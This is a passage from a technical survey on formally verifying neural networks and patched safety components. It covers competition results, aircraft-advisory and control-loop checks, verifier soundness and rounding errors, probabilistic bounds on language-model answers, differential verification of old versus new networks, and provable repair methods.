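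| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average, at most | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 62.5% |

Network size alone explains little of the difference in how many checks the verifier solved. It solved every check on the largest network, VGGNet-16, but fewer than two thirds on the transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so the verifier has a small region of inputs to cover. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

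The percentages do not estimate how often verification works in general. For the transformers and the two mid-sized image benchmarks, the designers removed cases that a basic linear relaxation could already prove, so the remaining ones are unusually hard. But they also made the transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and a simpler kind of normalisation. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the properties let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range. Verifying such a network is much easier than verifying a language model.

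The sentence classifiers look closest to a request filter, but only a small part of each is verified. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the two-layer network that classifies that list. Each property requires the network to give the same answer at every point in a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The verifier proved 433 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 647.

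By 2026 the competition had grown to 13 tools from 11 teams and 3,618 checks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again. The transformers moved into the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants, but they were the same small networks as before. A new version of the property language allows a property to refer to more than one network, which is necessary for comparing an old component directly with its replacement.

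### The aircraft networks, alone and in flight

ACAS Xu is the clearest success. Four of the benchmark's ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When Katz and colleagues first verified these properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Even if every check took the full time, an owner who patched these networks could repeat all 186 on one machine in just under six hours, and would probably learn whether the patch had broken any of the 139 proved results.

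These properties concern single pieces of advice, but safety also depends on what the aircraft do next. An earlier analysis of the whole system found the compressed prototype unsafe. To verify a network inside a control loop, a verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's output, bounds where the aircraft can go in response, and repeats this for every time step. Any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over into the next.

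*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. One problem involves VerticalCAS, a related system that gives climb and descent advice once a second. It uses nine small networks, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is already descending. The altitude difference must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

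CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, tested four rates of descent and two simple models of the pilot. One pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and the other always chooses the permitted acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

| Starting descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved safe | Proved safe |
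| 22.5 | Proved safe | Violation found |
| 25.5 | Violation found | Violation found |
| 28.5 | Violation found | Violation found |

Each verdict took less than a quarter of a second. In the second row, only the pilot differs, while the networks and starting conditions are the same. If the owner's model of the pilot is wrong, the proof may be worthless however carefully the verifier handled the networks. Even the two proofs in the first row cover only these two pilots, which the benchmark includes as a simplification for tools that cannot efficiently check every sequence of choices.

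CORA's results on the other problems show how quickly loose bounds can build up. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of possible positions grew so large that CORA returned "unknown". For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after its developers reduced each starting range to 40% of its original width, which left about 2.6% of the original starting states.

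The way a controller is trained can make it faster to verify. In one problem, CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a robot controller trained in the standard way, but only 2.3 seconds for a controller for the same robot trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. An owner who expects to patch a controller often may therefore save a lot of time by training it for easy verification from the start.

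### How a "verified" verdict can be wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. The 2025 competition included a benchmark, SoundnessBench, in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the 50 properties as verified, and CORA reported 18. The benchmark's designers think such verdicts probably indicate a bug. α,β-CROWN, which they also develop, found all 50 counterexamples.

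These errors were found because the designers had planted the counterexamples. For most properties, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the competition accepts a "verified" verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a wrong proof can pass unnoticed. The owner of a patched component, who probably runs only one verifier, is even less likely to catch the error.

Rounding causes further errors. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting any counterexample that came within a millionth of a violation. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the tool NNV got credit for 190 proofs out of 200 under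 strict scoring, but 19 of those counted as wrong with the tolerance. NNV has a statistical mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the errors.

For 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples. A counterexample that comes within 0.0001 of violating the property, without violating it, earns its finder full points but doesn't refute a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the checking software also rounds. An owner can reduce the problem by proving more than she needs, for example that a score stays above 0.01 when the filter only requires it to be above 0. The margin must exceed any rounding error. Some tools also account for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does when it runs on an ordinary processor.

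The verdict can also be wrong for the deployed model even when it is correct for the verified one, because engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory. The patched filter with weights (1, 1.3) gives the harmful request M a score of 0.01. If the deployed copy rounds its weights to the nearest quarter, 1.3 becomes 1.25, M's score drops to −0.025, and the filter misses the request.

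Verification tools can introduce such differences too. In the control-loop comparison, the tool immrax modelled each controller as reacting continuously, because it could not handle controllers that read their sensors at fixed intervals. One VNN-COMP benchmark came from a database application that originally used a tree of networks, in which one network selected the next to run. Verifiers couldn't handle this switching, so the designers trained a single larger network for the competition. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a proof about the larger network would not apply to the original tree. The safest practice is probably to verify the exact file that will run, with the rounding it will use, and to repeat the proof whenever either changes.

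### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proof-producing verifiers aim to make "verified" verdicts checkable too. They output a record of the steps behind each verdict, which a separate, much simpler program checks.

For branch-and-bound, the record can list every split, together with the lines that prove the property in each final region. To confirm that ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6, a checker would need to confirm three things:

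1. The regions [−1, 0] and [0, 1] cover the whole input range.
2. In the first region both ReLUs are zero, so the output is 0.
3. In the second region the first ReLU equals x and the second is at least 0.5·(x − 0.5), so the output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The checker doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split or the slope. It can be short enough for people to inspect closely, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A bug in the verifier's search would then waste time but not produce a false certificate.

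Checkable proofs matter more as verifiers become harder to inspect. Developers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in 2026. Its rank suggests that it works well, but a checkable proof would be better evidence than the reputation of the tool or its developers.

Kaulen and colleagues point to growing research on such proofs, including 2025 papers by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer and by Elboher and colleagues. Kaulen's group names mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, but the 2026 rules still awarded points for the verdict alone. Proofs may also become very long, since a hard property can require a huge number of splits. A checked proof covers only the network in the file, so it doesn't apply if the deployed copy has different weights.

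### Bounding a language model's answers

The methods described so far bound what a network does across a region of inputs. Language models are far too large for this, and their output is also sampled at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on another. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) therefore narrow the problem to the probability that a model's answer to one given prompt is acceptable.

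BEAVER needs a rule that labels each complete answer acceptable or not. It then builds a tree of possible answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Running the model once on a partial answer gives the probability of every possible next token. At any point,

lower bound = total probability of the complete answers found acceptable,

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the complete answers found unacceptable.

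For example, suppose a user asks a model for a password. The first run gives a probability of 0.6 that the answer starts with "No", 0.3 that it starts with the password, and 0.1 that it starts with something else. A second run shows that the model stops after "No" with probability 0.9, so the complete answer "No" has probability 0.54. A third run shows that it stops after the password with probability 0.8, so that answer has probability 0.24. After three runs, the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.54 and 0.76. Further runs can only narrow this range.

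The bounds are sound no matter when the process stops, because the upper bound counts unexplored answers as if they were acceptable and the lower bound leaves them out. BEAVER always explores the most probable unfinished answer next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

BEAVER's evaluation covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks: leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable answer was below 90%. For Llama-3.3-70B on the toxicity task, BEAVER proved 279 prompts risky and 1 safe, and left 20 undecided. A method that sampled whole answers and added up their probabilities proved only 34 risky, although it used more than four times as many runs of the model. On the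 insecure-code task, BEAVER left between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

The owner of a language model could run BEAVER before and after a patch. If a prompt was provably safe before and is provably risky afterwards, the patch has caused a regression, and the difference cannot be due to sampling chance. If the prompt is provably safe both times, the model still meets the 90% standard on it. If BEAVER leaves the prompt undecided, the comparison shows neither a regression nor that the model still meets the standard.

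These guarantees hold only under narrow conditions. Every patch requires a new run, and the bounds assume that the model samples tokens from its unadjusted probabilities. The experiments limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible answers grows rapidly with length. The owner also needs the model's token probabilities and a reliable rule for labelling answers. For toxicity, the rule was another learned classifier, so the proofs are about what that classifier flags.

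The most serious limitation for a safety component is that each bound covers only one prompt. Changing a single word creates a new prompt with no guarantee, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by drawing prompts at random from a defined collection of requests and adversarial instructions. On the email task, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the collection is risky for every model they tested. This helps measure a known kind of attack, but an attacker can write a prompt outside the collection.

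## Comparing the old network with the new one

To prove that a patched network still flags everything the old one flagged, a verifier has to bound how much the two networks' outputs can differ on the same input.

The obvious method, bounding each network separately and subtracting the bounds, can greatly overestimate the difference between them. Suppose the old network outputs x and the new one outputs 1.01x, for x in [0, 1]. The old output lies in [0, 1] and the new one in [0, 1.01], so subtracting the ranges allows any difference from −1 to 1.01. The true difference is 0.01x, which never exceeds 0.01. The overestimate arises because the subtraction treats the two inputs as independent, although both networks receive the same x. A smaller patch would not help, since the method would allow a difference of up to 1 even between two identical copies of the old network.

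An engineer can instead join the two networks into one that outputs their difference on a shared input, and run an ordinary verifier on it. Without ReLUs this works, because the verifier can keep x as a symbol and compute 1.01x − x = 0.01x. But when a ReLU may be on or off, the verifier can lose track of some of how the two halves are related. For example, two copies of ReLU(x) always have a difference of 0. If the verifier uses straight-line bounds for x in [−1, 1], the first copy is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least α·x. Even with the best slope, α = 0.5, these bounds only prove that the difference is at most 0.5. Splitting the input range at 0 fixes this example, but a network with hundreds of such ReLUs may need an enormous number of splits.

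In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested two leading verifiers of the time on identical networks. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which is incomplete, could not prove the networks equal however long it ran. Their own method took less than a second.

### Carrying the difference through the layers

Differential verification pairs each node of the old network with its counterpart in the new one. For each pair, it tracks the old value, the new value and the difference (new minus old). The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input.

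At a weighted sum, the difference is

Σ (new weight × incoming difference) + Σ (change in weight × incoming old value),

plus any change in the constant term. The first sum carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference that this layer creates.

At a ReLU there are nine cases, because each node of the pair may be always on, always off, or sometimes on and sometimes off. The difference becomes 0 if both are always off and stays the same if both are always on. If one is always on and the other always off, the difference is the value of the node that is on, with a minus sign if that is the old node. In the other cases the tool usually has to approximate, but the difference after a ReLU always lies between 0 and the difference before it.

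Take x in [−1, 1] and these two networks:

- old: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- new: 1.2·ReLU(1.1x) + ReLU(−x)

The calculation has three steps:

1. Before the first pair of ReLUs, the difference is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The second pair has no difference.
2. Both ReLUs in the first pair can be on or off, so the difference stays within [−0.1, 0.1].
3. At the output, the earlier difference contributes 1.2 × [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.12, 0.12]. The change of 0.2 in the output weight multiplies an old value in [0, 1] and contributes [0, 0.2]. The total is [−0.12, 0.32].

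The true range is [0, 0.32], while bounding the networks separately with intervals gives [−2, 2.32]. Splitting the input at 0 removes the remaining error, because the first pair of ReLUs is then either always off or always on on each side.

ReluDiff makes such splits automatically. If the first pass fails to prove the bound, the tool tests some sample inputs for a violation, then halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on both halves. To choose which input to split, it estimates how strongly each one affects the difference between the networks. Splitting an input that has a large effect on both outputs but almost none on their difference would waste time.

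### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, comparing each with a copy whose weights they had cut from 32 bits to 16. They ran 842 queries to check whether a score stays within a given ε of its old value throughout a region of inputs. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and neither of the other two verifiers proved more than 413. For one aircraft property, ReluVal examined more than 66 million subregions and ReluDiff only about 66,000. But on the largest network, a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden nodes, ReluDiff proved only 22 of the 100 queries in which every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels out of 255.

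One weakness of ReluDiff is that it often replaces a formula in the inputs with plain numbers when a ReLU may be on or off. Later layers then cannot use the lost information. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, address this with sloped bounds on the difference itself. If the difference d before the ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the difference afterwards is at least

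−l·(d − u)/(u − l)

and at most

u·(d − l)/(u − l).

NeuroDiff also represents some uncertain differences as variables so that they can cancel later. Suppose a difference e lies in [−0.1, 0.1] and reaches the output along two paths, once multiplied by 1 and once by −0.9. Bounding each path separately and adding the bounds gives [−0.19, 0.19]. Keeping e as a variable gives e − 0.9e = 0.1e, which lies in [−0.01, 0.01].

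Paulsen and Wang illustrate the gains on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two nodes each. They create the new version by rounding the old weights to whole numbers, and both inputs range from −2 to 2.

| Method | Computed range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds only | [−1.97, 1.42] |
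| NeuroDiff, sloped bounds and a named difference | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Each extra symbolic variable slows the calculation, so NeuroDiff adds only a limited number, starting with the early layers, where errors can grow through more of the later layers. The improvement matters most for strict requirements. The aircraft networks' scores range from −0.5 to 0.5, and for one property Paulsen and Wang required that they change by less than 0.01. NeuroDiff proved this for all 42 networks in 14 seconds, while an improved version of ReluDiff took almost four hours and proved it for 35.

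Teuber and colleagues noticed that NeuroDiff's code checks only one chosen output, usually the score of the predicted class. This is a serious gap when comparing decisions, because another class's score could rise above the checked score.

Their own tool, VeryDiff, checks all the outputs. It uses zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1. Several values can share an unknown, which can cancel when one value is subtracted from another. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between the two networks.

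On aircraft networks with 5% to 30% of their nodes pruned, VeryDiff settled 303 of 306 ε-equivalence queries, with 150 proofs and 153 counterexamples. Each query had a two-minute limit. α,β-CROWN, run on the joined networks, settled 271.

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without the third zonotope to see how much the difference bounds contributed. The bounds contributed almost nothing on the aircraft networks, where the tool still found 149 proofs without them and was typically a little faster on queries that both versions solved. On pruned digit classifiers, however, removing them cut the number of proofs from 352 to 23. This is probably because an aircraft network has only five inputs, so splitting their ranges soon makes ordinary bounds tight, while a digit classifier has 784 inputs, far too many to split finely.

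### What the bounds prove about the filter

The two-feature filter has no hidden layers, so its difference bounds are easy to work out. For the patch with weights (0.6, 1.4), the score change of −0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2 lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. This bound guarantees the same decision for every request that the old filter scored above 0.4, but not for the harmful request A, which scored 0.2.

The guarantee is also too cautious. It covers only requests with old scores above 0.4, which make up 36% of the area that the old filter flagged. The patched filter stops flagging about 14% of the old flagged area and still flags the remaining 50%, which the bound does not cover.

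Splitting helps here too. If the verifier cuts each feature's range at 0.5, the square of possible requests becomes four smaller squares:

- Where x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 at least 0.5, the score cannot fall, so every flagged request stays flagged.
- Where both are at least 0.5, the score falls by at most 0.2, so an old score above 0.2 is enough.
- Where both are at most 0.5, the old filter flagged nothing.
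- Where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 at most 0.5, the score can still fall by 0.4. A is in this square.

Together these results cover 72% of the area that the old network flagged. Further splits would raise this share, but no sound method could cover requests that the old network flagged and the patched one does not.

For a filter, the direction of a change in score can matter more than its size. The other patch, with weights (1, 1.3), raises scores by up to 0.3 and passes the one-sided test without any splitting. But a patch that might lower a score by 0.01 could cause the filter to miss a request that the old network only just flagged.

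### Why the same decision is hard to prove

Top-1 equivalence requires the two networks to choose the same class for every input in a region. Teuber and colleagues prove that finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so proving equivalence is coNP-complete. Earlier researchers had already shown that proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete.

Deciding whether the old and new networks disagree on some input is in NP for the same reason that single-network verification is. Given which ReLUs are on for a counterexample, both networks are linear and the disagreement is quick to confirm.

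To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the proof turns the verification of a single network into a comparison of two. The single-network problem asks whether some input satisfies a list of strict inequalities, each of the form "this expression is below 0". Let d(x) be the largest of the expressions, so that d(x) is negative exactly when x satisfies the whole list. A ReLU network can compute d(x), because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The two networks to compare are then:

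- an old network that always gives class 1 a higher score than class 2
- a new network that gives class 1 the score d(x) and class 2 the score −d(x)

The new network chooses class 2 exactly when d(x) is negative. The inputs on which the two networks disagree are therefore exactly the solutions to the original problem.

The old network here always makes the same decision, so the comparison can be hard even when the old component is very simple and fully understood. But the two networks have little in common, so the theorem does not show whether it is hard to compare a network with a lightly patched copy of itself.

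Difference bounds are of little help in proving Top-1 equivalence, because the property must hold on every input, however small the old network's margin between classes. Suppose the old network scores class a above class b by a margin m, and a patch changes that margin by at most 0.1 in either direction. The new margin is then at least m − 0.1, so if m is only 0.05, the bound allows the decision to flip. Tightening the bound to ±0.001 would leave the same problem for margins below 0.001. Only a bound showing that the margin cannot shrink at all would prove the property.

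The experiments support this argument. On one set of digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved Top-1 equivalence for 885 queries with its difference zonotope and 895 without it. Computing the difference zonotope took time that the tool could have used for further splits.

Difference bounds become useful once the property ignores close decisions. Every decision that δ-Top-1 equivalence protects has an old margin of at least

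t = ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

If the patch shrinks the margin by at most D, and D is no greater than t, every protected decision stays the same. In the example, D is 0.1, so the proof works for any δ of at least about 0.525. If D were 2, δ would have to be at least about 0.88.

The margin condition is exact for two classes, such as "flag" and "pass". With more classes, it also includes some decisions where the old network's confidence was below δ. For five classes and δ = 0.9, that confidence can be as low as 0.69. The proof remains valid because it covers everything the owner asked for, along with these extra cases. But the verifier may report a counterexample that doesn't count because the old network's confidence was below δ.

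### The particle-jet experiment

To test this property, Teuber and colleagues trained four small networks to classify particle jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Such networks could help decide which collisions to keep. This task has strict time limits, which make pruning attractive. The researchers removed 10% to 50% of the nodes, then trained the networks a little further. Combining the 40 pruned networks with five sizes of input region and eight values of δ gave 1,600 queries, each with a ten-minute limit.

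VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On queries that both solved, VeryDiff's median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was a factor of 324.5. That median comes from at most 18 queries, and α,β-CROWN ran on a single processor thread, so the speed-up may differ on other machines or networks.

Difference bounds explain little of the increase in certified queries, since VeryDiff still certified 73 without them. They did make some queries much faster, by up to 677 times at δ = 0.99. For one network, VeryDiff proved the property at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds with difference bounds, but without them it had covered only 19% of the region when it reached the ten-minute limit.

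VeryDiff found real counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries (89%), so no proof was possible for those. This is not surprising, since heavy pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 40%. Some of the successful proofs also guarantee very little. For three networks, the strongest guarantee either tool could prove was for δ = 1 − 10⁻⁷, which protects only the decisions that the old network made with almost complete certainty.

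### Reusing the old proof

Difference bounds can also extend an old certificate to a new network. For example, the old filter gave a score of at least 0.2 to every request with x1 at least 0.9 and x2 at least 0.3. With weights (1, 1.3), every score in that region rises by at least 0.09, so the owner can add the two numbers to get a new lower bound of 0.29 without verifying the property again. With weights (0.6, 1.4), scores in the region can fall by as much as 0.28. The lower bound is then −0.08, which doesn't prove the property, so the owner would need a full check.

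Another approach is to reuse the splits from the old network's proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that adds this to branch-and-bound verifiers. After verifying the old network, IVAN keeps a tree of how the verifier divided the problem. The leaves are the cases the verifier proved, and the earlier nodes are cases it had to split again because the bounds were too loose.

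After a small change to the weights, the same cases often remain easy or hard to verify. IVAN therefore starts the new proof at the old leaves and skips the attempts that failed last time. If a leaf no longer passes, the verifier searches for a counterexample or splits that leaf further. The new proof is as trustworthy as one from scratch, because the leaves still cover every input in the region and the verifier calculates new bounds for each leaf.

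Ugare and colleagues give an example in which the full proof requires bounds for nine cases. Five of these are leaves, so reusing the tree cuts the number to five. IVAN can also remove splits that did little to tighten the bounds and try the more useful ones first. With both improvements, the example needs bounds for three cases.

The pruning is important because reuse alone avoids fewer than half of the bound calculations. In a tree where every split creates two cases, more than half the nodes are leaves, and starting at the leaves still requires calculating a bound for each one. Reuse also saves the time spent choosing splits.

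IVAN was on average (by geometric mean) 2.4 times as fast as restarting the proof for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft networks. The largest speed-up was 43 times. These speed-ups would help an owner who patches often and has many properties to check. But if the original proof took a month, the new one would typically still take more than a week. IVAN also needs the old tree, so the owner would have to keep the record of each proof as well as its verdict.

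Ugare and colleagues prove that the two trees are identical if the weights change by less than a certain amount. They also found similar trees after larger changes, such as quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits. They mention repair and fine-tuning among the reasons for building IVAN. For a patch, the old tree would probably help least around the inputs whose answers the owner wanted to change, because the old bounds there describe behaviour that the patch removes.

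### From compressed networks to patched ones

The compression results are an optimistic guide to what an owner could prove about a patch, because pruning and quantisation are meant to preserve a network's behaviour, while a patch is meant to change it on some inputs.

The changes in the ReluDiff and NeuroDiff tests were tiny. Cutting a weight from 32 bits to 16 typically changes it by less than 0.1%, whereas the bad patch to the filter changed both weights by 40%. Teuber and colleagues measured the effect of larger changes on networks that classify grains of rice. When the absolute weight changes added up to less than 20, difference bounds gave median speed-ups of more than 100 times. The speed-ups shrank as the total grew, and were smaller for networks with four hidden layers than with two.

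A direct edit to a few weights may be much easier to check than fine-tuning, judging by the total change to the weights. Fine-tuning that moved each of an aircraft network's 13,000 parameters by only 0.01 would produce a total change of 130. This total is only a rough guide, because the same change has a larger effect in some layers than in others.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from digit classifiers that Teuber and colleagues pruned and then trained further. VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence for 484 of 3,200 queries with difference bounds and 106 without them, so the bounds still help after training has changed the weights. But even counting the 310 counterexamples it found, VeryDiff settled only about a quarter of the queries within two minutes each.

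The size of the region is a further problem. Most of the image queries cover small changes to one picture, but a frame condition covers everything outside the repair region R. If R is a box, a verifier can divide the rest of the input space into at most two boxes per input dimension, which is up to 10 for an aircraft network and up to 1,568 for a digit classifier. Some of these boxes would cover a large part of the input space, and bounds are loosest over large regions. The particle-jet queries do include large regions, but those networks have only 40 to 160 hidden nodes, and most of the queries failed.

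Differential verification also limits the kind of patch that can be checked, because it pairs the nodes of the two networks and so needs both to have the same number of layers. VeryDiff can handle layers of different widths by adding nodes with zero weights to the narrower one, so an owner could still compare versions after adding a few nodes to a layer. A patch that adds whole layers would need a workaround, such as adding layers to the old network that pass their inputs through unchanged.

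Rounding can undermine a comparison even when the patch is small. Teuber and colleagues left the 16-bit networks out of their evaluation because the available equivalence tools, including theirs, do not fully account for rounding. ReluDiff widens its intervals to cover its own rounding errors, but Teuber and colleagues consider this insufficient because the deployed network also rounds as it runs.

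When a comparison fails, the counterexample can still be useful because it gives the owner a specific input on which the old and new components disagree. The owner can then decide which one is right. If the old answer was right, the owner has found a regression before release. If the new answer is right, the patch has fixed an unreported mistake, and the owner should relax the frame condition to allow it.

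## Repairs that come with a proof

A verifier checks an existing patch, while a provable repair program also writes the patch. Given a faulty network and a specification, it computes a new network that provably meets the specification. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem this way.

An owner wants a patch to fix the stated fault and preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. The definition guarantees the fix, but it protects the other behaviour only if someone writes that into the specification. Most methods therefore prove that the fault is fixed but use a substitute for proving that other behaviour is preserved. Some make the smallest possible change to the weights. Others accept a remain set, a list of inputs on which the repaired network must keep its old answer.

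Tao and colleagues measure the damage instead of ruling it out. Their measure, drawdown, is the accuracy before the repair minus the accuracy after it, on test inputs outside the specification. Like any change in accuracy, it can be small despite many negative flips, because newly corrected inputs offset them.

If the specification is a finite list of inputs, a proof adds little to a test, because the owner can run the repaired network on the whole list. The repair method is still useful for finding weights that pass. The proof matters more when the specification covers a region of the input space, because the owner can't test every input in it.

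### The filter as a linear program

The two-feature filter flags a request when w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 1 is above 0. With its original weights of (1, 1), it misses the harmful request M. Suppose the owner keeps the constant −1 fixed, puts the requests A and B in the remain set, and wants every listed decision to have a margin of at least 0.05. The new weights must then satisfy three conditions:

- M is flagged: 0.1·w1 + 0.7·w2 − 1 ≥ 0.05
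- A is still flagged: 0.9·w1 + 0.3·w2 − 1 ≥ 0.05
- B still passes: 0.2·w1 + 0.4·w2 − 1 ≤ −0.05

The unknown weights are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added, so finding them is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves quickly. The owner also has to choose a goal, such as minimizing the largest change to any weight.

M's old score is −0.2, so it must rise by 0.25. If neither weight changes by more than t, M's score can rise by at most 0.1t + 0.7t = 0.8t, so t must be at least 0.3125. Raising both weights by 0.3125 also meets the conditions for A and B, so this is the smallest repair by the chosen measure.

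But the filter now flags a benign request at (0.45, 0.45) that the owner did not list, because the repair raised its score from −0.1 to about 0.18. If the owner adds this request to the remain set and solves the program again, the new weights are about (0.713, 1.398). The benign request passes again, but the filter now misses a harmful request at (1, 0.1) that it used to flag.

| Request | Old score | First repair | Second repair |
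|---|---|---|---|
| M, harmful | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, harmful | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| B, benign | −0.40 | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| (0.45, 0.45), benign | −0.10 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| (1, 0.1), harmful | 0.10 | 0.44 | −0.15 |

Both repairs correctly solve the problems the owner posed. She could protect a whole rectangle of requests by listing its four corners, because a weighted sum takes its lowest and highest values at the corners. If her demands conflict, the solver reports that no weights can meet them.

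### Solving for weights inside a network

The same method works for the last layer of most networks, because the final scores are weighted sums. It fails for earlier layers because a ReLU follows them. For example, a node that computes ReLU(w·x − 1) outputs 1 when w = 1 and x = 2. If w falls while x stays the same, the output is 2w − 1 until w reaches 0.5, and then stays at 0. Each ReLU adds such a bend, and a solver may have to consider a huge number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

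Goldberger, Katz, Adi and Keshet used a verifier to search through such combinations in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020). Their method finds the smallest change to a layer that fixes a list of inputs, but it is very slow. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, report that it could repair only 3 points of an aircraft network after running for a few days.

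The smallest change to the weights can also greatly reduce accuracy. Fu and Li examined digit classifiers that the method had repaired. Each classifier contained a watermark, a set of images with deliberately chosen labels, and the repair had to change the labels the network gave those images. The original network classified 96.8% of ordinary digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 87.5% after the removal of one watermark image, 57.1% after five, and 6.7% after 25, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

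Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, changes the network's design so that a repair doesn't switch any ReLUs on or off. A weight in a ReLU network normally affects both which ReLUs are on and what values they pass along. PRDNN separates these effects by using two copies of the weights. One copy stays unchanged and determines which ReLUs are on. The other determines the values, and the repair changes one of its layers. For any fixed input, the output is then linear in the changed weights, so a linear program can find the smallest repair in that layer or prove that the layer has none.

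In the example, suppose the owner wants an output of −0.5 at x = 2. The unchanged copy keeps the node on there, so the value copy can use w = 0.25 and output 0.25·2 − 1 = −0.5, which an ordinary ReLU cannot do. The drawback is that the output jumps from 0 to −0.75 as x rises past 1, where the unchanged copy switches the node on. Fu and Li criticise PRDNN for such jumps and point out that it doubles the number of parameters.

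A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions. Within each region, no ReLU switches on or off, so the output is linear in the input. PRDNN can repair whole regions because its repairs do not move the boundaries between them. If the repaired network meets a linear requirement at every corner of a region, it meets the requirement throughout the region.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters that violated one of its safety properties. The property covers a five-dimensional set of situations, but at the time they could compute linear regions for a network of this size in only two dimensions, so they repaired ten flat slices through the set. The property also allows either of two advisories. A linear program cannot express "or", so they required the repaired network to give whichever advisory the old network had scored higher.

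PRDNN repaired all ten slices in 21 seconds by changing the last layer, the only layer where a change could meet the requirements. The repaired network also gave acceptable advice at 5,176 of 5,466 other points where the old one had failed, and it stayed right at all 5,466 points where the old one had been right. Fine-tuning made the advice wrong at 650 of those points. But Sotoudeh and Thakur had sampled the points in a similar way to the failures, so the result may be weak evidence about flights in very different situations.

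The results on foggy digits are less favourable to PRDNN. The specification required the right answer at every point along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. Editing one layer with PRDNN raised accuracy on other foggy images by 42.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clear images by 2.4. Editing the next layer instead gave a gain of 46.0 points and a loss of 5.9. Fine-tuning with one choice of settings gained 60.0 points on foggy images and lost 3.2 on clear ones, but with another choice the loss on clear images was 31.4. The better fine-tuning run therefore beat the second PRDNN repair on both measures, although it could not guarantee that the specification was met.

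### Keeping the original architecture

Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, does not change the network's design. It adds conditions that keep each ReLU in a chosen state, on or off, at the inputs under repair. Under these conditions the bends cannot occur, so a linear program is enough. For the single node at x = 2, the extra condition is 2w − 1 ≥ 0. No weight that meets this condition gives −0.5, so APRNN would have to change something later in the network instead. It can change the weights of one layer, plus the constant terms (biases) of that layer and all later ones.

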